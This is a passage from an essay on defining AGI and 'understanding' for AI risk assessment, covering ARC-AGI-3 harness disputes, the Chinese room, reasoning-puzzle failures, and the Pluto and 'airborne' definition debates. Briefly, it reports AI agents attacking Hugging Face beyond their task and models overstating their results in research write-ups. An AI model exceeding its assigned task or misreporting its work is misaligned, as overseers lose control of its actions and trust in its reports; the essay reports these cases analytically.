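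In 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in a comment in *Nature* that human-level AI already exists. They held that general intelligence does not require perfection or mastery of every field, since no person has either. In Carnap's terms, this is an argument from similarity. A man with severe amnesia cannot store new memories, but his friends would still call him intelligent, so a definition that requires every ability may have moved too far from the everyday word. Critics replied that matching a person's answers is not enough if a system does so by approximating statistical patterns. Both sides could accept every test result, so their dispute bears on risk only if how a system produces its answers affects how it behaves in untested conditions. If it does, the critics should say what failures they expect.

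### ARC-AGI-3, from under 1% to 100%

ARC-AGI-3 is the most exact attempt to put Chollet's definition into practice. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes games of at least six levels each, played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Players have a handful of possible actions and get no instructions. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so knowledge of the world should help little. Scores depend on how many actions a system needs compared with people who are also new to the game.

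In March 2026 the best AI systems scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, while humans could solve 100% of the games. The human figure shows only that people could finish every game, whereas the AI score also falls when a player wastes moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games. The gap in March was still very large, but about half as large as these figures suggested.

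By July GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% on games that ARC Prize keeps private. This puzzled OpenAI, whose model had solved open problems in mathematics and beaten a Pokémon game. Its researchers found that the test harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI switched on two settings from its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize answered that a standard setup without any company's special settings keeps comparisons fair.

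The same disagreement led to Astra's two scores in September, 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in the adapted one. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted harness even with its reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best result in the standard harness. Keeping its earlier work helped Astra more than increasing its reasoning effort did. Many reports then compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The Next Web admitted that its own launch coverage had done this. In the standard harness, Astra's 62.7% is still eight times Sol's score from two months earlier.

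The harness can even change which company's model ranks as more intelligent by ARC Prize's measure. In November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Faisal (2026) noted in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 earned its perfect score in the adapted harness. In the standard harness it scored 70.3%, behind Fable 5.2 at 79%, according to two November posts by the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

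ARC Prize defends the standard harness because it thinks a future AGI should be able to cope with a minimal interface. OpenAI prefers to test its models under the conditions in which customers use them. A risk assessor has reason to go further than either, because an attacker will use whatever setup works best. In a third harness, which let Astra run code, the model wrote a small library of tools for one maze game, including programs that planned routes and predicted the guards' movements. An assessor needs to know what the model can do with such tools, which a score for the model alone doesn't measure.

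The measure of efficiency also matters. ARC Prize counts only actions, not how much a model thinks. By that measure, Astra beat the typical human tester on 96% of levels, using about half as many actions on average. But the run cost $17,332, while ARC Prize paid people about $12.78 per game attempted. The same money would have paid for more than 1,300 human attempts, far more than the number of games in the test. ARC Prize calls its choice of measure opinionated. Someone who cares about how fast a model learns from experience may find it reasonable, but someone who wants to know whether many attackers could afford the model would count money.

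The story is some evidence that an exact definition can be useful. ARC Prize had predicted that machines able to solve the games would still need many more moves than people. The machines didn't, and ARC Prize acknowledged this. People who had said only that AI lacked "real" intelligence would have had no comparable way to discover that they were wrong.

ARC Prize still declined to call Astra AGI, but it had not changed its standard in response to the result. It had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, since the games are closed and predictable, unlike the world. Its definition covers *any* skill a human can acquire, and no finite set of games can test that, so the test, though exact, did not settle whether Astra is AGI.

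Training models for a test can also make its scores less informative. While checking Google's Gemini 3 on an earlier version of the puzzles, ARC Prize noticed that the model's reasoning used the correct colour for each number, though nobody had told it which colours the numbers stood for or named the test. ARC Prize concluded that similar puzzles were well represented in the model's training data. Developers can generate such puzzles by the million and train on the solutions, which makes a high score weaker evidence of how a model would handle something new. ARC Prize's remedy is to make hidden tasks unlike the public examples, but a company that wants its model called "AGI" will still have a reason to train it for the test.

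### Whether a new definition changes the subject

Peter Strawson objected to Carnap's method in 1963. He granted that exact concepts may be useful in science, but he thought they could not solve philosophical problems about everyday concepts. If someone is puzzled about what thinking is, giving them a formula for expected reward answers a different question.

Strawson's objection is strong against anyone who offers $\Upsilon$ as the solution to an old puzzle about the mind. It is weaker in risk assessment, where people want to know what harm could occur and have no particular need to preserve the everyday meaning of "intelligence". Thomasson discusses a similar case, the concept of death. People need it to decide when doctors may stop treatment and when heirs may inherit. Once machines could keep a patient breathing and surgeons could transplant organs, the old concept was too imprecise for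 those decisions. Objecting that the new definition had changed the subject would not help a doctor decide whether to switch off a ventilator.

Thomasson holds that whether a repair to a concept succeeds depends on what the concept is for, and definitions of AGI have several uses. Aguilera Briones wanted one that independent judges could use to settle whether AGI has arrived, so a false "yes" would be a serious failure. Someone who wanted a definition to trigger precautions early would accept false alarms, and a forecaster would want one that follows measurable trends. No single definition is likely to be best for all three purposes.

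Nguyen doubts that a universal definition of "intelligence" is achievable. He thinks people keep revising the word as they build new machines, so it does not work as "mass" does in physics. He suggests that debates would be clearer if people had a separate term for each facet, such as performance, reasoning or efficiency, as in Chalmers's subscript gambit. That seems right, but it gives up much of the original hope, because an assessor would have a list of abilities instead of a single measure.

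### Who controls usage

*Conceptual Engineering and Conceptual Ethics* (Burgess, Cappelen and Plunkett, 2020) lists four ways to deal with a defective concept: live with it, abandon it, improve it, or replace it for certain purposes. Even if researchers agreed on an excellent definition, they would still have to get people to use it, a difficulty philosophers call the implementation problem.

Herman Cappelen, one of the book's editors, thinks the problem is severe. He thinks a word's meaning depends on how people introduced it, how it passed from speaker to speaker and how people use it now. Nobody has all this information or knows how it combines to fix a meaning. He concludes that people who expect to predict and bring about a change of meaning are under an illusion.

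The events of September fit his pessimism. All four definitions were available when Brockman and Huang made their claims, but neither man stated one. As the 99.9% score spread, press reports left out its conditions, even though the score is far more exact than the term "AGI".

Thomasson replies that Cappelen has made the meanings of words needlessly mysterious. In the ordinary sense, people often know what a word means and can correct somebody who doesn't, such as a four-year-old who asks for toast and then complains that it is toasted. She proposes treating words as cultural artifacts, with functions and norms of use like other artifacts. Historical linguists can trace how words changed without anyone planning it, and people who understand those changes may be able to bring about others on purpose. She also mentions more modest replies. Koch argues that people have collective control over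 meanings in the long run, even if no individual does. Pinder argues that much conceptual engineering needs only a change in what particular speakers mean.

Thomasson's account is more convincing where somebody can enforce the norm. ARC Prize can decide what counts as an official ARC-AGI-3 score and print the name of the harness beside it. A journal can ask contributors to say which definition of AGI they are using. Nobody has that authority over a chief executive's posts on X, and her account gives no reason to expect a definition to spread there because it is good.

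Pinder's more modest aim may be enough for risk assessment. A company's security staff need to record the definition, test, harness and date beside each score, so that someone reading the report next year can tell whether a rise from 63% to 99% came from a better model or a different setup. The public does not have to adopt their meaning of "general ability" for this to work.

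## Whether "understanding" predicts what a system will do

Even when a security team carefully documents a system's test scores, someone may object that the system "doesn't understand" what it is doing. People usually mean this as a reason to worry less. Under Chalmers's method, they would drop the word and say what they expect the system to get wrong. But some philosophers think machines really do lack understanding, and that dropping the word would hide this fact. Even if they are right, it may not be a reason to worry less.

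### The Chinese room

In the 1970s Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story a man's hamburger arrives burned and he storms out without paying. A program could answer that he didn't eat the hamburger, though the story never says so. Some researchers held that such a program literally understood the story.

The philosopher John Searle (1980) answered them with a thought experiment in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with piles of Chinese writing and an English rulebook for choosing which symbols to hand out in response to others, based only on their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call one pile a story, another questions, and the symbols he hands back answers. He gets so good at following the rules that nobody can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He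 has done everything a computer does when it runs a program, yet he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He concludes that running a program, however good, is never enough for understanding.

Searle argued against "strong AI", the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind. He did not object to using computers as tools for studying the mind.

The most common objection is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook and the notes, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and leave the room, and he still wouldn't know the Chinese for "hamburger". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a subtler reply, that running the program might create a second mind. If the people outside asked in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What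 did you have for breakfast?", the answers would not be about Searle, so his failure to understand them may not show that nobody does.

Philosophers still disagree about Searle's Chinese room argument, but both sides accept that the room's answers are perfect, so they disagree only about inner states. If people outside pass in a description of a hospital's network and the room returns commands that open its patient records, the records are exposed whether or not anything in the room understood the commands.

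### From no real desires to no real danger

In a 2014 review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Searle concluded that there was no real danger of superintelligent computers rising up and killing us by themselves, because they have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency" (quoted in Hibbard, 2014, *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*). He accepted that unconscious computers could fly planes and win at chess, but he thought that a malicious machine would need real malice, which only a conscious being could have.

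Häggström, in *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, accepts the Chinese room argument for the sake of discussion and shows that it doesn't rule out an uprising. He uses the term "z-desires" for whatever plays the part of desires in machines that have no real ones. A chess program that adjusts how it judges positions by playing huge numbers of games against itself may develop a strong tendency to put both rooks on the same file, which no programmer asked for. Its opponent has to deal with those rooks whether the program desires or only z-desires to put them there. In the same way, a machine with a z-desire to get rid of people would be just as dangerous as one with a real desire to do so. Searle could not easily deny this possibility, because he had accepted that a computer might in principle duplicate all the outward behaviour of a human brain.

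*Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), from the AI risk research institute MIRI, credited Searle's review with drawing out ambiguities in how people think about minds, but criticized it for barely addressing Bostrom's argument. That seems fair. Searle could have defended his conclusion by arguing that only conscious beings make plans nobody gave them. That would have been a claim about behaviour, and the attack on Hugging Face would count against it, since OpenAI's agents went well beyond their task. If Searle was right about consciousness, it may matter a great deal to whether people can wrong a machine or blame it, but it doesn't make anyone safer from one.

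### The octopus

In a 2020 paper, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist, did make claims about performance. They imagine two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is superb at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will reply to almost anything. Then it cuts the cable and answers A itself.

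The octopus can handle small talk. When A describes a catapult for coconuts, the octopus can reply that it sounds like a great idea, because B used to say such things. But then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, and it has no earlier conversation to copy. Bender and Koller conclude that it never learned what the words mean, because it had only their form to learn from, and that A would eventually discover it wasn't B.

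The two arguments contain several claims, and evidence about behaviour bears on only some of them:

| Claim | What it is about | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Running a program is never enough for understanding (Searle, 1980) | Inner states | Nothing a machine says, since Searle grants it perfect answers |
| Machines without consciousness won't turn on people by themselves (Searle, 2014) | Performance, inferred from inner states | A machine doing serious harm that nobody told it to do |
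| Text alone can't teach a system what words mean (Bender and Koller) | The system's connection to the world | Depends on the theory of meaning |
| A system that learned only from text will fail when something new happens (Bender and Koller) | Performance | Good answers in new situations |

Bender and Koller tested the last claim on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They told it about the bear and the sticks, and its advice was useless. They also found that it couldn't reliably finish the sentence "Three plus five equals". Later models overcame both failures. OpenAI reported in 2020 that GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, got every two-digit addition in a test right after seeing a few examples, and current chatbots give sensible advice about bears.

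One defence of Bender and Koller's argument is that it was never about models trained on more than text, and developers now also use pictures, people's ratings of answers and the results of running computer code. Bender and Koller had explicitly imagined a model that read programs without ever seeing what the programs did. This defence protects the argument, but it leaves the argument with little bearing on the systems companies now sell. It also doesn't explain GPT-3's arithmetic, because GPT-3 was trained only on text.

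### A field split down the middle

Researchers disagreed about whether language models could understand language. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael et al., 2022) reports a survey of natural language processing researchers conducted some months before ChatGPT appeared. Of those who took a side, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some meaningful sense, and 67% agreed for models that also had images or other data. In the United States, 61% of respondents agreed about text-only models, compared with 31% in Europe.

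The survey deliberately left "understand" undefined and told respondents to answer according to how they thought their field *should* use the word, so some of the split was probably disagreement about what the word should mean. Many respondents complained about the lack of a definition, but only 3–5% called any of these questions ill-posed.

Respondents who thought that text-only models could understand were more likely to think recent research was moving towards AGI (a correlation of 0.42, where 1 would be perfect agreement in ranking) and that scaling up existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in the field (0.30). Their views on understanding were less closely related to their fears about AI. Some 36% of respondents thought AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war this century, but the correlation between that belief and the one about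 understanding was not among the twenty strongest in the survey, which puts it at about 0.28 or lower.

In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) reviewed the arguments for and against the view that models understand language, and the physical and social situations it describes, in anything like the way people do. According to *Understanding Understanding* (2024), they offered no definition of understanding and concluded that people need to distinguish different modes of understanding, since a machine's may differ from a person's.

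The survey and the review are about systems much weaker than today's, and the researchers' predictions can now be compared with what happened.

### What the predictions got wrong

In 1960 the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued that computers would never translate well without human help. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen," about a boy who finds his toy box. A reader knows that "pen" means a playpen, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel held that no imaginable program could work this out, since it would need so much knowledge of the world, but language models now do it routinely.

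Gary Marcus has argued for years that language models lack understanding, and *Understanding Understanding* describes how he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis catalogued telling mistakes. In 2022 Marcus named five things he expected AI to be unable to do in 2029, including converting arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that dozens of agents under one researcher did this for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes agents doing the same for the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of about 15,000 pages, and finding errors in the published version. Two proofs don't establish that AI can convert arbitrary ones, but it is hard to think of a more demanding pair, and 2029 is still some way off.

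Two AI-written proofs count against the broader prediction that models can only rearrange what people have already written. Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP in November 2026. The statement concerns which formulas a computer can evaluate with a reasonable number of additions and multiplications, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it since the late 1970s. The models could draw on earlier mathematics, as any mathematician does, but nobody had written the proof for them to copy.

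### What the predictions got right

The sceptics also had successes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle's colleague Hubert Dreyfus argued from 1965 onwards that explicit rules could not capture human understanding. He was largely right about the method his opponents were using, since the systems that eventually handled ordinary language well learned from examples, but he was not right about what computers could do by other methods.

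Many people predicted that models would be brittle, meaning that a small change to a familiar problem would cause them to make mistakes. In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple added irrelevant remarks to school arithmetic problems, for instance that five of the kiwis somebody picked were smaller than average. Many models subtracted the five small kiwis. Accuracy fell for every model they tested, by as much as 65%.

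Tom McCoy and colleagues made the most impressive prediction of this kind in 2023, without using the word "understanding". They reasoned that a system trained to predict likely text should do worse when the correct answer is an unlikely piece of text, even on a task with a fixed rule. They asked GPT-4 to decode a simple cipher in which every letter moves a set number of places along the alphabet. With the same rule each time, it got 51% right when the hidden message was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. Someone who had said only that GPT-4 didn't understand ciphers would not have known which messages it would get wrong.

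*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, reports a more recent failure. Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had not seen. With thousands of dollars to spend on experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but still fell short.

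Within two months, AI systems proved a famous open conjecture and failed to match a piece of ordinary recent research. The claim that they understand fits the first result and the claim that they don't fits the second, but neither would have helped anyone predict which task they would succeed at. How easily attempts can be checked is a better predictor. A computer can check each step of a proof quickly and reliably, so a model can try many times and keep what works, whereas testing a training method is slow and expensive and gives noisy results. This explanation may be incomplete, but it suggests that the next success may come in areas such as finding software flaws, where an attacker also learns at once whether an attempt has worked.

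These cases are well known, and bold predictions that failed are easier to remember than cautious ones that held. The cases are therefore not a fair sample of what sceptics have said, and they can't show how often sceptics are right.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

A 2025 dispute shows how hard it can be to separate a claim about understanding from a claim about a test. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave puzzles to "reasoning" models, which write out long working before they answer. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves, so the researchers could increase the difficulty precisely by adding disks.

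The models solved the easier puzzles, but beyond a certain difficulty their accuracy fell to nearly zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at about eight disks, or 255 moves. The models wrote more working as the puzzles got harder, but close to the collapse they wrote less, though they had plenty of room to write more. Giving them the solution method in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that such models might be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning", and newspapers covered the findings.

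Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a paper that he says the AI model Claude Opus mostly wrote. The paper makes three objections, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

One test by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple used a puzzle in which pairs of people cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. The researchers marked models wrong for failing to solve versions with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which provably have no solution. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment using only solvable versions, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. This fault in the test doesn't explain every failure, however, because Shojaee and colleagues also reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed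 with three pairs, a version that can be solved in 11 moves.

Lawsen also argues that models ran out of space, or stopped early because they expected to run out. He estimates that each move takes about 10 tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write), so a limit of 64,000 tokens rules out solutions for more than about 12 disks. But eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the limit. He suggests that the models chose to cut their answers short, since one had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

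Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested this by asking for only a few moves at a time, so that no single answer was long. Gemini still began to fail at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse, struggling with as few as four disks and often moving the same ones back and forth endlessly. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also found that a shortage of tokens was not the main problem in its Tower of Hanoi tests. The models of 2025 really were bad at carrying out a long series of moves by hand.

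The last objection bears most directly on "understanding". Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran too few trials to give a reliable rate. He took this as evidence that they understood the solution. A sceptic can answer that such programs are common online, so a model could have memorised one. Both sides can agree that the models could write the program, that they couldn't reliably carry out its steps themselves, and that nobody knew how much they had memorised. They can learn more about memorisation by inventing a puzzle with new rules and testing models on it. If they still disagree about whether to call this combination of abilities and failures "understanding", they disagree about what the word means.

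Agents can run the programs they write, and this is the important fact for a risk assessment. A model that loses track after working through 200 moves itself can write a program to make them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face the following summer worked this way and kept going for days. The collapse still matters when a system must track many steps without such tools. Shojaee and colleagues warned that their puzzles cover only a narrow part of reasoning.

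### Understanding well enough for what?

In *On Travelling Concepts* (2025), the Dutch philosopher Martin Stokhof thinks it is a mistake to treat "Does it understand?" as a yes-or-no question. He calls understanding a travelling concept, one that people recognise as the same in different settings although its requirements change. We say that a schoolchild and an engineer both understand calculus, but we expect different things of them. Understanding also comes in degrees, and people judge it against a comparison class, as when they say that someone understands something well for a four-year-old.

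Following Wittgenstein, he treats understanding mainly as an ability to act correctly. We often use exam questions as a proxy for that ability. But if someone can say that Amsterdam is in the Netherlands and can't find either on a map, we wouldn't say they know where Amsterdam is. Chatbots may likewise give the correct answer without having the ability it normally indicates.

Stokhof thinks that people will decide whether AI systems "understand" largely by how well the systems fit into human practices. That is a plausible forecast of how people will use the word. An assessor can't wait for usage to settle, but can use his idea that understanding is always relative to a purpose, and ask whether a system understands something well enough for a particular job.

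For predicting what a system will do, "understanding" can usefully mean correct transfer to new cases. A system understands a subject, for a given purpose, to the extent that it gives the same answer when a case changes in ways that don't matter, and a suitably different answer when the case changes in ways that do. The kiwi problems test whether the answer stays the same after irrelevant changes. Most exams test neither condition, because they include each case only once.

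Pharmacists at the hospital that was considering an AI system to draft advice about patients could write 200 new cases about drug doses and make two altered copies of each. One copy would change the patient's name and mention a hobby, and the other would add kidney disease, which would make the usual dose dangerous. The system might be right about 98% of both the original cases and those with a new name and hobby, but only 70% of those with kidney disease. If the hospital then used it to draft dose advice for 10,000 patients a year, 500 of them with kidney disease, it should expect about 150 wrong drafts for those 500 and 190 for everyone else. The system would be right almost 97% of the time overall, but the hospital would still have good reason to make a doctor check every draft for a patient with kidney disease.

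The test turns the nurse's objection, that the system only predicts text, into a number, and it could also prove her wrong.

The same kind of test works for attacks. Researchers can take a program with a known flaw, rename everything in it, and see whether a model still finds the flaw. Then they can fix that flaw and plant a different one. A model that finds only the original flaw has probably memorised the attack, and defenders can protect themselves by fixing known flaws. A model that also finds the new flaw threatens software that nobody has attacked before.

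People who conclude that AI is safe because it doesn't understand are thinking only of attackers. Poor transfer to new situations makes a system less dangerous when an attacker uses it, but it also makes the system more dangerous when a doctor trusts it.

*Understanding Understanding* proposes judging systems by their explanations as well as their answers. That could help the pharmacists, since a draft that gives the right dose for the wrong reason may fail on the next patient. But a model can produce a good explanation that had no part in producing its answer, so the pharmacists should check the explanation against altered cases. They will also need to write new cases for each new model, because its developer may have trained it on the old ones.

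## What earlier changes of scientific terms did to public decisions

Hospital pharmacists can check an AI system's advice on doses without agreeing on what "understanding" means. Public bodies often have less freedom to leave a term unsettled, because a rule or a budget may depend on it. The long argument over whether Pluto is a planet did the public no harm, but the one over whether COVID-19 was "airborne" may have led to deaths.

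### Pluto loses a vote

"Planet" originally meant a light that wandered among the fixed stars. By the middle of the twentieth century it meant one of nine bodies orbiting the Sun, and few people saw a need for a definition until astronomers began finding other icy objects beyond Neptune. In 2005 Mike Brown of Caltech announced one of these, 2003 UB313 (now called Eris), which was about the size of Pluto. There seemed to be no good reason to call Pluto a planet but not Eris.

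The International Astronomical Union, which sets official names in astronomy, spent two years on a definition of "planet". Its first committee worked for a year without agreeing, according to *Pluto Demoted*. A second committee drafted a definition based mainly on roundness. It would have kept Pluto as a planet and added Ceres, 2003 UB313 and Pluto's moon Charon, as Schilling reported in *Planets and Dwarf Planets*. Within eight days, astronomers meeting in Prague rewrote the draft to require that a planet also have "cleared the neighbourhood" around its orbit, which Pluto has not done.

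The International Astronomical Union (2006) reported that its members adopted a new definition of "planet" on 24 August 2006, by a majority so clear that nobody counted the votes. A separate resolution making Pluto a "dwarf planet" passed by 237 votes to 157, with 17 abstentions. More than 2,500 astronomers had taken part in the meeting, so at most about one in six voted on Pluto. Members rejected another resolution, which would have called the remaining eight "classical planets" and left room for dwarf planets to be planets too.

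The dispute over whether Pluto is a planet was almost purely verbal, since both sides agreed about its size, shape and orbit. Brown called the result of the vote scientifically good, even though it meant that the object he had discovered would not count as a planet. NASA's New Horizons probe, launched seven months before the vote, flew past Pluto in 2015 as planned. Many planetary scientists, who care more about a body's geology than its orbit, went on calling Pluto a planet, and this did no harm either.

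Some astronomical terms do affect safety. Astronomers call an asteroid "potentially hazardous" if it is more than about 140 metres across and its orbit comes within about 7.5 million kilometres of the Earth's. If they halved that distance, some asteroids would drop off the list, and people might watch them less closely. Whether a definition would upset schoolchildren was a real consideration in the debate over Pluto, but nobody proposed defining "potentially hazardous" that way.

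### What "airborne" meant in 2020

On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) posted on Twitter, "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne." The journalist Maggie Fox called the post a "moment of shame" in Scientific American's *A Fight About Viruses in the Air Is Finally Over*. Infection control specialists used "airborne" as a technical term for diseases such as measles and tuberculosis, whose germs can float across a room or into the next one. Most people who read the post would have taken it to mean that they couldn't catch COVID-19 from the air.

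The specialists divided the particles people breathe out by size. *How did we get here*, a history of these terms, gives the usual scheme, in which "droplets" are larger than 5 or 10 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) and fall to the ground within one or two metres, while "aerosols" are smaller than 5 micrometres and stay in the air. Advice to keep a couple of metres apart follows naturally from this scheme.

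The physics behind the 5-micrometre dividing line is wrong. In still air, a small particle falls at a speed roughly proportional to the square of its diameter. A ball of water 5 micrometres across takes about half an hour to fall 1.5 metres. One 20 micrometres across falls sixteen times as fast but still takes two minutes, long enough for a gentle draught of 10 centimetres a second to carry it 12 metres. A particle about 100 micrometres across falls the same height in only a few seconds, which is why some researchers prefer 100 micrometres as the dividing line, according to *Modelling airborne transmission of SARS-CoV-2 at a local scale*.

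The argument for relying on distance used "droplet" in two senses. The reasoning was that the virus travels in droplets and droplets fall within two metres, so people more than two metres apart are fairly safe. In the first premise, "droplet" meant anything larger than 5 micrometres, and in the second it meant something that falls quickly. Particles between 5 and 100 micrometres fit the first definition but often don't fall quickly.

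*What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* (Jimenez, Marr and colleagues, 2022) traces some of the resistance to long before the pandemic. In 1910 the American health official Charles Chapin argued that contact spread most infections and that air rarely did. He was fighting an old belief in disease-bearing vapours, which he thought distracted people from hygiene. Later specialists tended to accept that a disease was airborne only when it infected people well away from the patient, and they attributed infections nearby to droplets. But the air a patient exhales is also most concentrated nearby, so both theories predicted infection at close range, and the classification led specialists to treat this ambiguous evidence as support for droplets.

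### How much of the delay came from the word

Fox blames the delay on leaders who "clung too tightly to precision and semantics". If she is right, we should find that officials who used a better definition, or none, gave better advice sooner.

Japan's response to COVID-19 is the best case for acting without first settling a scientific term. In March 2020, the government's advisers noticed that infections clustered in certain places and told people to avoid closed spaces, crowds and close contact. They did not first establish that the disease was "airborne", since evidence about where people were catching it was enough for this advice.

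Fox's argument fits Britain less well. Barry Jones, a doctor who campaigned for better protection of health workers, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) that a group of modellers had advised the government's scientific advisers on 14 April 2020 that the virus probably spread by aerosol and that the dividing line should be 100 micrometres instead of 5. He said officials ignored the advice. Jones was a party to the argument, but if his account is right, the better definition was available within three weeks of WHO's post and did not change the guidance.

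By December 2020 some officials had changed their minds about the science but still could not agree on what to do. Minutes of a meeting on 22 December record Colin Brown, then at Public Health England, as saying, "Our understanding of aerosol transmission has changed." He raised the possibility of moving to FFP3 respirators, tight-fitting masks that filter out fine particles, as a precaution. According to BBC News' *High-grade masks evidence weak, Covid inquiry told*, the minutes appeared to show disagreement over the proposal. People who accept that a virus spreads through the air can still disagree about whether respirators prevent many infections on a ward, where staff wear them badly or take them off to eat.

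Supply also mattered. British guidance kept respirators mainly for staff doing procedures thought to produce aerosols, such as putting a tube into a patient's airway. An advisory paper in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's evidence notes that wider use would require training, supplies and checks that each mask fitted its wearer. When the US surgeon general, Jerome Adams, told Americans in February 2020 to stop buying masks, he said both that masks did not protect the general public and that health workers needed them.

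WHO published its detailed guide to indoor ventilation in March 2021, almost a year after the post. Shortages can't explain that delay, because opening a window requires no supplies. Doubts about the evidence may explain part of it, though weak evidence should have been enough to justify such easy advice. The belief that the virus fell to the ground within two metres seems a better explanation, because anyone who held it had little reason to think about windows.

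The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *We coped, but only just* (2026) supports treating these as separate causes. It finds that the first infection-control guidance was flawed because it assumed the virus spread by contact and failed to consider how much it spread by aerosol. It lists the shortage of protective equipment as a separate failing. Its first recommendation, as Patient Safety Learning (2026) quotes it, is for clear decision-making structures and "a cautious approach to transmission risk", neither of which a new definition would provide.

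No one can say exactly how much each cause contributed. The old definition probably delayed advice about shared air and mattered less for respirators in hospitals, where people would have argued over evidence and supply under any definition.

The causes also affected one another. In hospitals, "airborne" referred to both a way of spreading and a package of measures. "Airborne precautions" meant a special isolation room, respirators for staff and limits on moving the patient. A hospital manager who accepted the word for COVID-19 seemed to be accepting these measures for every patient who had it, in a month when there weren't enough respirators. People who worried about supply therefore had a reason to resist a claim about how the virus spread. How many of them reasoned this way is unknown, but the same worry was plainly part of the discussion when WHO later revised the terms.

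### The new vocabulary of 2024

The World Health Organization (WHO) began the revision in November 2021. It consulted 41 technical experts, including engineers, physicists and clinicians, some of whom held "mutually exclusive and diametrically opposed positions". One draft received 523 comments. The experts kept revising until every member could accept the text, "even if less than wholeheartedly", whereas the astronomers had voted. WHO's *Global technical consultation report on proposed terminology* came out in April 2024 with the support of public health agencies from Africa, China, Europe and the United States.

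It replaced droplets and aerosols with "infectious respiratory particles", which come in a continuous range of sizes. They can infect people "through the air" in two ways. In "airborne transmission/inhalation", a person breathes them in, at any distance. In "direct deposition", they land on the mouth, nose or eyes of somebody close by. The new terms distinguish these routes by what happens to the particle, so nobody has to infer its behaviour from its size.

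The experts' report states, with "NO" in capitals, that there is no suggestion that full airborne precautions, which are expensive, should apply wherever short-range airborne transmission is known or suspected. It says hospitals should choose measures according to how severe a disease is, how many people are immune and what is affordable, and should keep the existing "droplet precautions" against direct deposition for now. WHO planned more research before changing any guidance on infection control.

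They did not all agree about this, according to an annex. It says that if small particles can infect people at short range, anyone applying the precautionary principle may have to give full airborne precautions to everybody at risk, with legal and financial consequences that would be greatest for poor countries. That disagreement, about how much to spend on an uncertain danger, remains after the change of vocabulary.

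Critics can fairly complain that the document took more than two years and changed no precautions. But the new terms make it easy to say "this disease spreads through the air, and we can't afford respirators for everyone", which was true for many hospitals in 2020 but hard to say using the old term. The chemist José-Luis Jiménez, who thought it "terrible" that WHO took years, told Fox that researchers can now get money to study indoor air because the subject has become respectable.

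### Swine flu and the meaning of "pandemic"

People resisted the word "airborne" because of what it would commit them to. In 2009 WHO called swine flu a "pandemic", which committed some governments to do more than the disease seemed to justify.

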